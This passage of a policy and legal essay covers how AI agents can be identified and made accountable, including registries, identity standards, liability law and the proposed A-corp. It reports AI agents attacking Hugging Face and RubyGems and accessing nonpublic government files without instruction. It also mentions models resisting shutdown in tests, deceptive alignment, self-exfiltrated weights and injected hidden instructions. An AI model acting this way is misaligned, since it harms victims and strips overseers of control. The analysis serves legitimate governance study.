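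Signatures can also lead investigators to the wrong person. If an attacker's hidden text made the subagent book the tables, the chain of signatures still ends with the organiser, who had nothing to do with the attack. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US agencies' October 2026 guidance on AI incidents reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. To work out who, if anyone, instructed an action, investigators need to see what the agent read as well as who authorised it.

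### Registries and checks on operators

A registry lets people look up who is behind an identifier. It need not be public. Chan and colleagues compare an intermediary that keeps the names private to an internet provider, which can share customer details in a criminal investigation. A registry entry is only as reliable as the check behind it. For example, anyone can register an agent under the ERC-8004 blockchain standard, and the entry may lead only to an anonymous wallet.

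Arbel and colleagues would build the check into company law. Each A-corp, their proposed legal entity run by AIs, would have identifiable human owners and a digital certificate. The law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate, so a supplier would have good reason to ask for it before signing a contract. The rule would help the victim of a break-in less, because an intruder can act without showing a certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and discuss legal mandates.

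They compare thin identity to the checks banks run on customers to detect fraud and money laundering. Before opening an account for a person, a US bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. Companies that supply models, computing power or payment services could run similar checks for agents. These checks would confirm that a real person or company opened the account, but not who controls the agent now, since the customer may have lent the account to somebody else or opened it on another person's behalf.

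An identity check also has to record whatever fact a later rule will depend on. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A name and a payment card would not have helped, because neither establishes nationality. If Anthropic had verified every user's nationality in advance, it could have obeyed the order without cutting off Americans, but it would have held sensitive data about a great many people in case such an order came.

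### Attribution in three incidents

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how quickly an operator can trace an attack to its own agents. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and press coverage of it date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The chain of responsibility was short because OpenAI had developed the model, was running the agents and had set their task, with no outside deployer or user involved.

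In another case, an OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, but the report reached the government only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that month that the agent had accessed nonpublic files. According to Biometric Update, a government review found no access to sensitive personal data. If an operator deleted its logs after 60 days, the evidence of an act in June would normally be gone by September. Operators therefore have to keep logs for at least as long as victims typically take to notice an incident.

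Outsiders have much less evidence for tracing an agent. In May somebody attacked RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. Anyone can put those letters in a name, so they would be weak evidence in court unless the operator's own records supported the link.

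### Standards in late 2026

NIST has done much of the US government's work on agent identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The proposal drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October NIST followed it with ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet the principles, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

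These principles work better for an employer that controls its own agents than for a restaurant contacted by a stranger's agent. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that NIST's project, as first proposed, was not meant to cover external agents from untrusted sources. NIST has since decided to look at consumer uses as well as business ones, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

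The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is at an earlier stage. When Otsuka and colleagues examined a leading draft on agent authentication in April, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security". The IETF's November meeting included an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. Participants also discussed a problem with OAuth, the protocol that lets a person give one service limited access to an account on another. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that the field has not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one running instance of it. The distinction mattered less when every instance did much the same thing.

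China has gone further in issuing identifiers. In June it released a seven-part national standard on connecting agents, which includes identity codes and a unified system for managing them, as Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) reports. By late July the authorities had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, according to the Chinese news report *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (华声在线, 2026). That is a small number for a country where DeepSeek's agent application alone has more than a million users. The standard is also only guidance. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for further standards on agent identifiers, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the plan does not yet specify how to authenticate an agent or establish its authority to act for a user.

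In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a group on trust and identity for people and agents, with the backing of 54 governments. A common format would help a business, such as a restaurant, read a foreign agent's ID. But as Biometric Update points out, a technical standard cannot determine who must use it, who checks that they do or what happens if they don't.

### What the law requires

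Governments have mostly regulated AI products and their output, not the identity of individual agents. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Otsuka and colleagues say takes effect in August 2026, requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system and that AI-generated content carry machine-readable marks. Under this rule, the restaurant would know that a machine had made the booking but not whose machine it was. The Act also provides for a register of high-risk systems, but it lists products, not running instances. The EU's digital identity wallet is for citizens, though Otsuka and colleagues think the same cryptography could one day support authorisations for agents.

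The United States had no federal law on AI identity when Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April. China requires providers of public-facing generative AI services to file them with the authorities, but this again identifies the service, not each agent. Singapore's cybersecurity agency calls on organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and to stop agents from passing their privileges to one another without explicit permission. None of these measures requires everyone who runs an agent to register it.

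Lawmakers have paid more attention to the excuses defendants can make. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) objects in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when several companies' agents interact. The law's wording seems to deny the defence to all of them. The bigger limitation is that claimants must still prove their case, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

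In October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack into systems.

### Why a name may not be enough

Even if the restaurant identifies both the organiser and the planning company, it still has to give a court a reason to make one of them pay.

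Negligence is one possible claim. Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, summarised its requirements in *Panel* (Keith, 2026). The defendant must have owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that failure must have caused an injury the law recognises. The organiser probably had no reason to expect 60 reservations. The planning company was better placed to prevent them, since it could have capped the number of bookings per job. Whether the lack of a cap was unreasonable may depend on whether other restaurants had already complained, so the restaurant would want the company's records of earlier failures as well as this one.

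Another route is agency law, which makes a principal answer for what an agent does with authority. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that US courts will apply it to AI agents by asking what the person or company behind the software authorised. Authority is actual when the principal gave permission through an instruction, a setting or a habit of letting similar acts pass. By asking for one dinner, the organiser hardly authorised 60 reservations that she would never use. It would be different if she had switched on a setting to hold several options.

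An agent can also have apparent authority, when the principal's own behaviour leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. A company that puts an agent on its website to talk to customers will find it hard to disown what the agent tells them. But the organiser had given the restaurant no such impression, because the bookings were in invented names. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. If the organiser had found out about the reservations and sent her guests to the restaurant, she could not easily have denied responsibility for the bookings.

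These limits protect principals from paying for everything an agent does in their name. A human agent who exceeds their authority is usually liable for the harm, so the victim can sue the agent instead. An AI agent has no legal standing and no money, so when it exceeds its authority, the victim may have to bear the loss unless the principal or the deployer was at fault in some other way.

Fault is harder to prove when a chain of agents crosses company boundaries. Srinivasan considers an agent built by one company that hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third. No human chose that combination, and the harm may come from the interaction even if each agent worked as designed. A court can hold several parties jointly responsible, but it must first know what each contributed. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to require traceable records of these interactions before harm forces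 courts to improvise. Developers of the underlying models are even further removed from the harm, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for them in particular.

Some wrongs also require intent, which is hard to find when no person wanted the harm. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a proposal for civil cases by the law professor Daniel Gervais and the researcher John Nay. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and Gervais and Nay would let them attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it in a similar way. A court would consider, among other things, how far the system departed from its instructions and whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles. This could help victims of an agent's fraud. It is less suitable for criminal cases, and speakers on the panel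 that Keith reports warned against presuming a developer's criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

An organisation might name an employee as responsible for each agent. Matthias Artzt, a lawyer, and John deVadoss, an AI researcher, think this achieves little by itself. In their view, oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm (*Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*). An employee nominally in charge of thousands of agents may have none of these, and the organisation may use that person as a scapegoat.

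Companies also use contracts to pass the cost to one another. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term may determine whether the planning company can recover money from the provider, but it should not bind the restaurant, which never agreed to it.

Knowing the deployer's name would be enough if lawmakers adopted strict liability, which makes a deployer pay for harm its agent causes even if the deployer was not careless. The restaurant would then need to show only that the company's agent had made the reservations. But deployers would also pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented, which could discourage useful services or make them more expensive. Strict liability would also give deployers more reason to hide who runs an agent.

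### Models without a gatekeeper

Most of these proposals rely on a company that can refuse service. A developer that runs its own model can check its customers, keep logs and cut off an agent. Once it has released the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and remove any identification the software adds. Several people may modify the model in turn, which the panel speakers said also makes liability harder to establish.

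Other gatekeepers can help trace some agents to a responsible person. Somebody who runs an open-weight model on rented chips has an account with the computing provider, and an agent that buys things needs a payment service. Websites can refuse agents without an ID, but recognising an agent is difficult when it behaves like a person or uses a person's password. Refusal also protects only those who can choose whether to deal with the agent. The defence contractor in Arbel and colleagues' home-network story never agreed to deal with anyone's agent, and an intruder on private hardware would have had no reason to identify itself. In such cases investigators still depend on ordinary police methods, such as following payments and seizing computers.

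### The privacy cost

A system that could trace everything agents do would also record a great deal about the people who use them. Flanagan imagines somebody who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instructions to the agent would reveal all of this, whereas a browsing history might show only visits to airline websites.

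If an agent used one permanent identifier everywhere, an airline, a clinic and a prospective employer could combine what they knew about its user. Chan and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity can threaten people's safety and deter whistleblowers. Criminals could also use leaked activity logs to learn whose agents are worth attacking and which websites those agents visit, then plant hidden instructions there.

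An agent could reduce this exposure by using a different pseudonym for each service, as holders of personhood credentials do. This protects privacy but hampers an investigator who suspects that one operator has harmed many victims. An intermediary that can trace the pseudonyms back to the operator would solve the investigator's problem, but thieves and governments would want its records.

Universal identification is therefore hard to justify, because it would collect the most data about people who obey the rule, while a determined criminal could evade it by running an open-weight model outside the system. A requirement that rises with the potential damage is easier to defend. An agent that reads a public timetable need not identify anyone, but one that signs a lease or moves large sums should have a verified person or company behind it. For acts in between, an institution may not need a name.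 If the restaurant had asked for a $100 deposit with each reservation, the 60 deposits would have covered its loss without anyone tracing the agent.

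## Punishing the agent itself

Because AI agents have no legal standing, their victims can sue only the people and companies around them. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to penalise AI agents directly. They argue that a penalty can change what an agent does by obstructing its goals, though they don't claim that agents feel fear or shame.

### When a penalty deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In the simplest version of his model, a penalty deters an offence if

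p × S > G

Here p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the offender, S is what the offender loses if punished, and G is the gain from the offence. A larger penalty can therefore make up for a lower chance of detection.

If an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating a customer, and half of all such frauds lead to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $2,000 to deter the fraud.

| What the court takes | Loss if caught | Average loss per fraud | Does it deter? |
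|---|---|---|---|
| The instance, which costs $1 to restart | $1 | $0.50 | No |
| A fund of $100,000 that all the copies share | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| One of 1,000 shell companies with $100 each | $100 | $50 | No |

The shells together hold the same $100,000 as the fund, but a court that catches one copy can take only that copy's $100. In this example, splitting the fund equally among 50 or more shells removes the deterrent.

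Even an undivided fund works badly against many frauds at once. If 200 copies each cheat a customer out of $1,000 on the same morning, they gain $200,000 and risk only the $100,000 in the fund. A human gang would need 200 willing members to do the same.

The shells are an example of what the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name. A party that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a $200 safety check lowers a delivery company's chance of causing a $10,000 accident from 5% to 1%. The check prevents $400 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. A company that would have to pay the full damages will do the check, but a company with only $1,000 to lose will skip it, because it would save only $40 on average.

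Shavell also showed that judgment-proof parties engage in risky activities too often and buy too little liability insurance, because insurance would make them pay for harm that otherwise falls on victims. Lawmakers can respond by requiring minimum assets or, as they do for drivers, insurance. Most judgment-proof people are poor, but an operator can deliberately leave an agent with almost no assets.

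### The argument for making agents liable

Arbel and colleagues rest their case on four premises:

1. Holding only humans liable leaves gaps.
2. AI agents change their behaviour when its costs and benefits change.
3. Penalties can influence AI agents only if the law gives them thick identities, by drawing boundaries around groups of AI systems with stable, shared goals.
4. AI systems that control property will organise themselves into such groups.

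If these hold, a court can influence agents by taking their property, and it never has to settle how many agents there are.

To illustrate the gaps left by holding only an AI agent's owner responsible, Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart responsible after one of its employees went on a killing spree. Managers rarely order such crimes and often cannot foresee them, but the employee can prevent them simply by not committing them. An AI agent's owner is in a similar position to the managers, since checking every decision would remove the benefit of having an agent. The owner may also be dead, abroad or unable to pay.

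They expect agents' goals to differ from their owners' because training teaches by example, and an agent can learn the wrong lesson from examples, just as a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may learn only to avoid that room. Models also practise on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and being rewarded for persistence may teach them to pursue goals in general. An agent's instructions, stored memories and task also influence its goals, and some of these influences conflict.

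The gaps are narrower than the Wal-Mart example suggests. Strict liability encourages owners to run fewer agents or wait for a safer version, even if they cannot prevent a particular accident. Arbel and colleagues therefore go too far in stating that liability gives an owner no incentive when preventing the harm was impracticable. Penalizing the agent directly also does little when its owner cannot pay, unless the law requires someone to fund the agent's company. The gap is widest when an agent has no living or identifiable owner.

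The third premise follows from the example of the twins Anna and Betty, in which punishing one twin never deters the other if she does not care about her sister. The same problem arises with rewards. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models resisted shutdown in tests. Arbel and colleagues point out that this can make an agent accept shutdown only if a model run from the preserved weights would have the same goals. If the agent's goals belong to a single conversation, preserving the weights won't make it accept shutdown.

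### How an A-corp works

The A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, is meant to turn the fourth premise into law. A human sets one up by registering as its owner, and a sale takes effect only once the new owner is registered. Like an ordinary company, the A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager, which can then spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager can also give other AI systems limited permissions. One instance might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another to buy equipment for up to $100. Each permission can expire, and the manager can withdraw it at any time.

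A bank or supplier would check the credential against a public registry before dealing with the A-corp. If an instance with a $100 limit tried to spend $200, the payment would fail, as a card payment does above the cardholder's limit. The check would take milliseconds, and the bank would not need to know whether it had dealt with the same instance the day before.

Any act that carried a valid credential would count as the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would recognise no separate agent to blame. If the manager gave an AI system broad permissions and it emptied the bank account, the manager would have no legal remedy.

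This strictness gives the manager a reason to share control carefully. Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the key. It might at first let the Copenhagen instance only compare taxi prices, then grant it more authority as evidence of cooperation grows. The Copenhagen instance might accept these terms because it cannot buy anything without an A-corp.

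An AI system with very different goals could still do limited work, and the A-corp could pay it by letting it use some of the company's resources for its own goals. Copies would not automatically get full access. An agent whose goal is for users to get help can safely share the key with its copies, but one whose goal is to provide the help itself would be competing with each copy for the same money.

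Some managers will misjudge whom to trust. Arbel and colleagues expect selection to remove those managers' A-corps, because an A-corp whose AI systems work against each other will run out of money for computing and stop operating. The surviving A-corps should pursue consistent goals, and so have thick identities, without anyone having to inspect the models.

### Do current agents respond to penalties?

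Arbel and colleagues argue that agents respond to incentives. As evidence, they note that agents already work around obstacles, for example by moving a job to a cloud service when a computer is too slow. They also built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal penalties, and they invite sceptical readers to try it.

The people proposing this method ran the simulation themselves, and a model that reads about a fine in a simulation doesn't lose any money. There is little independent evidence. The experiment with AI-run firms in *Institutional AI* gives the premise some support, because outside enforcement worked better there than instructions. But models are sensitive to the order of options, which is a bad sign for a method that relies on them to weigh costs. Hadfield and Koh cite tests of strategic economic reasoning in which the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored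 only 33% better than guessing. Current models are far more capable, so that score is weak evidence about them.

Researchers could test the premise more directly by giving long-running agents real budgets, as OpenLife did, along with opportunities to cheat. If Becker's condition holds for the agents, cheating should fall sharply once the average fine exceeds the gain. The researchers could then fine a copy of the agent that cheated, instead of the agent itself, and see whether cheating still falls.

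Even an agent that weighs penalties perfectly may have nothing to lose. The fourth premise relies on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, that every agent needs money, computing power and legal permissions to achieve its goals. This is true only while the agent is working. An agent whose only goal is to book a flight by Friday has no use for money on Saturday, so a fine a month later cannot obstruct that goal. Penalties suit agents that run continuing businesses, such as the warehouse manager in one of Arbel and colleagues' examples, better than agents that finish one task and stop.

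An agent that can calculate the expected penalty can also try to reduce it by hiding evidence. If this lowers the chance of a penalty from 50% to 0.5%, the average loss from the $100,000 fund falls to $500, and the $1,000 fraud becomes profitable again. An A-corp's signed records would make some frauds harder to hide, because every contract and payment would carry a credential. They would help much less against a break-in, which requires no signature.

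### Whether owners would hide behind A-corps

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps limited liability, so that owners normally lose no more than the money they invested. They think this would encourage people to register their agents. As with ordinary companies, courts could still "pierce the corporate veil" and make owners pay personally if the owners had used the company for fraud, mixed its money with their own or left it with too little capital. Owners would also be liable for wrongs they ordered, and careless developers for the systems they built.

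They consider whether AI systems might form a separate A-corp for every instance, but think registration costs and capital would discourage it. They draw a comparison with AT&T, which has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

Taxi owners, however, have split their businesses in just this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a taxi in New York sued a shareholder in ten taxi companies, most of which had two taxis each and only the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court refused to hold the shareholder personally liable merely because the companies had too little money, and said that changing the insurance rules was up to the legislature. An owner of A-corps could follow the same plan with thousands of companies and have software do the paperwork.

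Registration fees would have to be high to prevent this. US states typically charge between about $50 and $500 to form a limited liability company. Suppose a shell costs $500 to register and holds $100. If a court dissolves it after a fraud, the operator loses $600. If the chance of that is 50%, the average loss is $300, and a $1,000 fraud would still be profitable. The fee and the assets together would have to exceed $2,000 to deter that fraud, and every honest small business would face the same cost. Treating all the A-corps of one owner as a single debtor would be more precise, but it would require reliable records of who ultimately owns each one.

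Owners can also undermine the incentives inside an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disapproves of the AI systems' goals could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. The AI systems have less reason to protect assets that the owner could withdraw at any time, and victims would have nothing to claim once those assets were gone. They suggest that owners may prefer to pay successful AI systems a kind of salary. Lawmakers could also limit withdrawals while claims are pending, and existing law already lets courts reverse some transfers that cheat creditors.

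The law professor Lynn LoPucki goes further, arguing for a ban on companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. He also doubts that regulation can control them, since they could move to the least strict jurisdiction. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can control access to their markets and to computing power. These controls should restrain an A-corp with American customers more than one that deals only with other offshore companies.

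A requirement that agents have human owners may be open to fraud. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a fictional standard from 2035 under which every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. In the story, an agent complies by buying identity credentials, hiring people to pass its biometric checks and naming an heir that it controls. When its real owner dies, the agent inherits itself. The story is speculative design and provides no evidence that agents can do this today, but it identifies a weakness in any register that checks whether an owner exists and not whether the owner controls the agent.

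### What selection rewards

Selection may give A-corps consistent goals without making them lawful. An A-corp whose AI systems all cooperate in fraud has consistent goals, and will go out of business only if penalties exceed what the fraud brings in.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a market in which machines that favour making more machines take over, even though every firm aims for profit. This happens because firms cannot perfectly tell these machines from ordinary ones.

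A small advantage in growth rate can compound into a large one. Suppose one type of A-corp grows by 10% a round, and another grows by 12% because it spends slightly more of its income on copies. If the faster type starts with 1% of the market, it has about 6% after 100 rounds and 99% after 500. A round could be short for agents that copy themselves in minutes, although limited supplies of chips and electricity would slow the growth.

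The A-corp registry would show who owns an A-corp and what its agents may do, but not how much of its income goes into making more agents, so it would not provide the transparency the model requires. Regulators could require A-corps to report this in their accounts. Customers also provide some discipline because they won't order from an A-corp that delivers nothing, but they may not notice when one delivers slightly less than promised.

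*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) offers a way to examine how law enforcement affects selection. The instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all. In the basic model it uses, each instance chooses one of two actions with a fixed probability that its copies inherit. Selection favours the probability that makes the lineage grow fastest in the long run.

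Suppose each instance that works honestly earns enough for 1.5 instances in the next round. Fraud earns enough for 3, but there is a chance q that the authorities uncover the method, in which case every instance using it leaves no successors. If a share f of the instances commit fraud, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

(1 − q) log(1.5 + 1.5f) + q log(1.5 − 1.5f)

This is highest when f = 1 − 2q, for values of q up to one half.

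| Chance that the authorities uncover the fraud in a round | Share of fraud that grows fastest |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 50% or more | 0% |

A lineage that relied entirely on fraud would die out the first time the authorities uncovered it, so the fastest-growing lineage is one in which some instances stay honest. If the authorities instead caught each instance separately, with the same 20% chance, a lineage that always cheated would average 2.4 successors per instance and outgrow the honest one. Penalties that hit a whole lineage at once therefore reduce fraud. They eliminate it only when q reaches 50%. At that point fraud no longer produces more successors on average than honest work, which is Becker's condition measured in copies instead of dollars.

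These models leave out the people who decide which agents to copy. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, consider Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. They find it unconvincing as it stands, because some evolutionary processes are much less Darwinian than others. Dog breeders selected for tameness, and businesses may likewise keep the agents that follow instructions. But A-corps are supposed to run without continuous human oversight, which leaves more of the selection to the market.

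Such selection already happens on a small scale. Hu and Fangting describe Spore.fun, which launched in 2024 and runs agents that hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successors. A study of it found that some agents survived market pressure, others died out, and some exploited the platform's rules. Because the agents supported themselves by selling tokens, their history is weak evidence of how A-corps would behave under a functioning legal system.

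### Deception and the growth of AI wealth

An AI system might obey the law only until it was powerful enough to disobey. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment, and an A-corp could make it worse by giving the system money. Arbel and colleagues reply that a deceptive system would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would keep those resources where courts can see and confiscate them. Lawful ways to earn money would also make rebellion less attractive. Other A-corps would have reason to resist a rogue one because they would benefit from trade and legal order. The tools A-corps developed to check their own subordinates could also help humans monitor A-corps.

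Confiscation can stop an A-corp that depends on banks and data centres that obey courts, but it is of little use against one that deceives everybody until it no longer needs those services. The argument that A-corps would restrain one another also holds only if they differ. If most ran on the same model, a flaw that led one to break the law could lead many to do so at once. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could require developers to use varied training methods, which would reduce this risk.

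They extend the same idea to models that copy their own weights to an outside computer. The weights cannot act until somebody pays to run them, and sellers of computing power would have more legal protection if they dealt with an A-corp instead of an unregistered copy. This should deter lawful sellers, but not criminal ones, from serving unregistered copies, though a stolen payment account could hide from a seller that its customer is one.

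Successful A-corps might also come to control much of the economy even if they never broke the law. Arbel and colleagues answer that AI will produce great wealth in any case, and that without A-corps a few technology companies may receive most of it. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Taxing AI systems might discourage work less than taxing people does, since AI systems may have no use for leisure. Humans would still vote, and could bar A-corps from critical sectors or limit their size until they had a good record.

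This reply assumes that economic power won't turn into political power. Companies can't vote, but they already lobby governments and threaten to move jobs elsewhere. A state that depended on A-corps for most of its tax revenue might find them hard to restrain. Their human owners could in principle replace the AI managers, but owners living on the profits might have little wish to do so.

### Alternatives to the A-corp

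The A-corp is one of several ways to make somebody or something answer for an agent's conduct.

| Approach | What changes the agent's conduct | What copying does to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | The company's AI systems risk losing its assets | Shells can shrink the assets at risk | The AI systems may not respond to penalties |
| Limited legal personality | A court can seize the agent's money or software | Other copies may keep running | The court has to reach the money or the computers |
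| Law-following AI | Training leads the agent to refuse unlawful acts | Copies inherit the training | Users can retrain open-weight models |
| Sanctions on a model or developer | The developer pays or has to withdraw the model | One sanction reaches every copy the developer controls | Innocent customers may lose the service |
| Liability for humans only | Owners and deployers pay | Copies can multiply the owner's debts | Some agents have no owner whom a court can reach |

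Leibo and colleagues propose tailoring rights and duties to each kind of agent, and cite maritime law as a precedent. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is in another country, behind several companies, so the victim can sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't come to court and pay, the court can seize and sell the ship or its cargo. Similarly, a court could seize the money of an agent that had outlived its owner, or "arrest" its software.

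This would deal with a case that the A-corp handles badly, since an A-corp must have a human owner. But a court can stop a ship by chaining it to a dock because the ship is one large object, while shutting down an agent in one data centre may leave a copy running in another. Seizing the agent's money is more promising if a bank holds it, and much less so if only the agent has the key to a digital wallet.

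The bundle can also consist of rights alone. Leibo and colleagues cite New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of Māori efforts. Its status recognises the local people's duty to care for the river as an ancestor. For an agent that trades, lawmakers might choose almost the opposite bundle, allowing it to hold a deposit and appear as a defendant but not to own land or fund political campaigns.

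In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should build agents to refuse unlawful acts even when their principals request them, a design that does not rely on penalties. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal enough to commit crimes for their principals. In their view, the law can impose duties on an AI agent without making it a legal person with rights of its own.

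This approach works for an agent that has no money or will shut down as soon as its task ends. Copying also helps, because each copy starts with the same training. In the home-network story, an agent that recognised the default passwords as a route into somebody else's system would have refused to use them, and nobody would have needed to decide whom to punish.

Deciding what the law requires is difficult because statutes conflict across borders and even courts disagree about many of them. An agent that refused every doubtful act would be of limited use, while one that took chances would sometimes break the law. Clear and serious prohibitions, such as those on fraud and violence, are therefore a better starting point than the whole law. Developers would also need to test whether agents follow the law when they believe nobody is watching.

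A regulator could instead sanction the model by suspending it or ordering its developer to retrain it. Retraining changes the agent's dispositions directly, so it works whether or not the agent cares about losses. Suspension is less precise because it stops lawful uses as well as unlawful ones, as Anthropic's customers found when the company disabled two models for 18 days.

Making the developer pay is useful when a fault costs each customer too little to be worth fixing. Suppose a flaw causes a $100 loss in one job out of every thousand. Over ten million jobs, the losses total $1 million. An individual customer loses only ten cents per job on average and is unlikely to investigate, but a liable developer would have good reason to spend $300,000 on a repair. Developers also tend to have more assets than an agent's company would. The case for making them pay is weaker when a customer has changed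 the model or given it reckless instructions, because the developer may have been unable to prevent the harm.

The most conservative choice is to hold only humans and their companies liable for what AI systems do, which avoids having to establish an agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jack Balkin as a leading supporter. Hadfield and Koh warn, however, that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and that even strict product liability has exceptions. They expect lawmakers to need new rules, whether for registering each agent to a responsible human or for giving agents assets that courts can seize.

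Lawmakers can combine the two by making owners liable and also requiring each agent's business to hold assets or insurance. A victim can then collect even if the owner has disappeared, and payment doesn't depend on whether the agent responds to the threat of losing money. If further experiments show that agents do respond to that threat, the requirement will also deter them. The asset requirement is therefore the most useful part of the A-corp proposal, and lawmakers could adopt it without accepting that AI systems are actors in their own right.

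### State laws against AI personhood

At least three US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. The references to nature in these laws reflect opposition to measures like the one that protects the Whanganui River.

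A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have declared AI systems nonsentient, barred them from owning property or managing a company, and placed responsibility for the harm they cause on their owners and users. Such a ban on managing companies would prevent an A-corp from working, because AI systems have to manage it.

The effect of the shorter bans is less clear. An A-corp's supporters could argue that the legal person is a company with human owners, and that the AI systems inside it have no more personhood than a firm's accounting software. Opponents could reply that a company controlled solely by AI gives the software, in practice, the personhood the legislature meant to deny it. Ordinary company law is also an obstacle, since Delaware, where many large US companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

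Some states have moved in the other direction. Arbel and colleagues point to Wyoming and Tennessee, whose laws recognise decentralised autonomous organisations and allow an algorithm to govern them. They consider an A-corp a modest step from there. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, did not take up the idea.

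## Sharing out authority and duties when an agent copies itself

A spending limit on each copy doesn't limit what the copies can spend together, so Blycha and colleagues also want a limit for the whole group. Suppose a purchasing agent that may spend $1,000 hands its work over to ten copies of itself. If each copy inherits the full permission, together they can spend $10,000. If the agent divides the permission instead, each copy can spend $100 and the total stays at $1,000. If each of the ten copies makes ten more and passes on a full $1,000 permission, those hundred copies can spend $100,000.

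Some permissions can't be divided, such as permission to delete a customer database. Ten copies with this permission can still delete the database only once, but any of them might do it by mistake or after being hijacked by an attacker. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%.

### What helpers inherit in coding agents

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how much authority coding agents pass on to the helpers they start. They examined OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and worked out which participants could cause each one. The participants include the main agent, its helpers, the user who approves requests and, in some settings, an AI reviewer.

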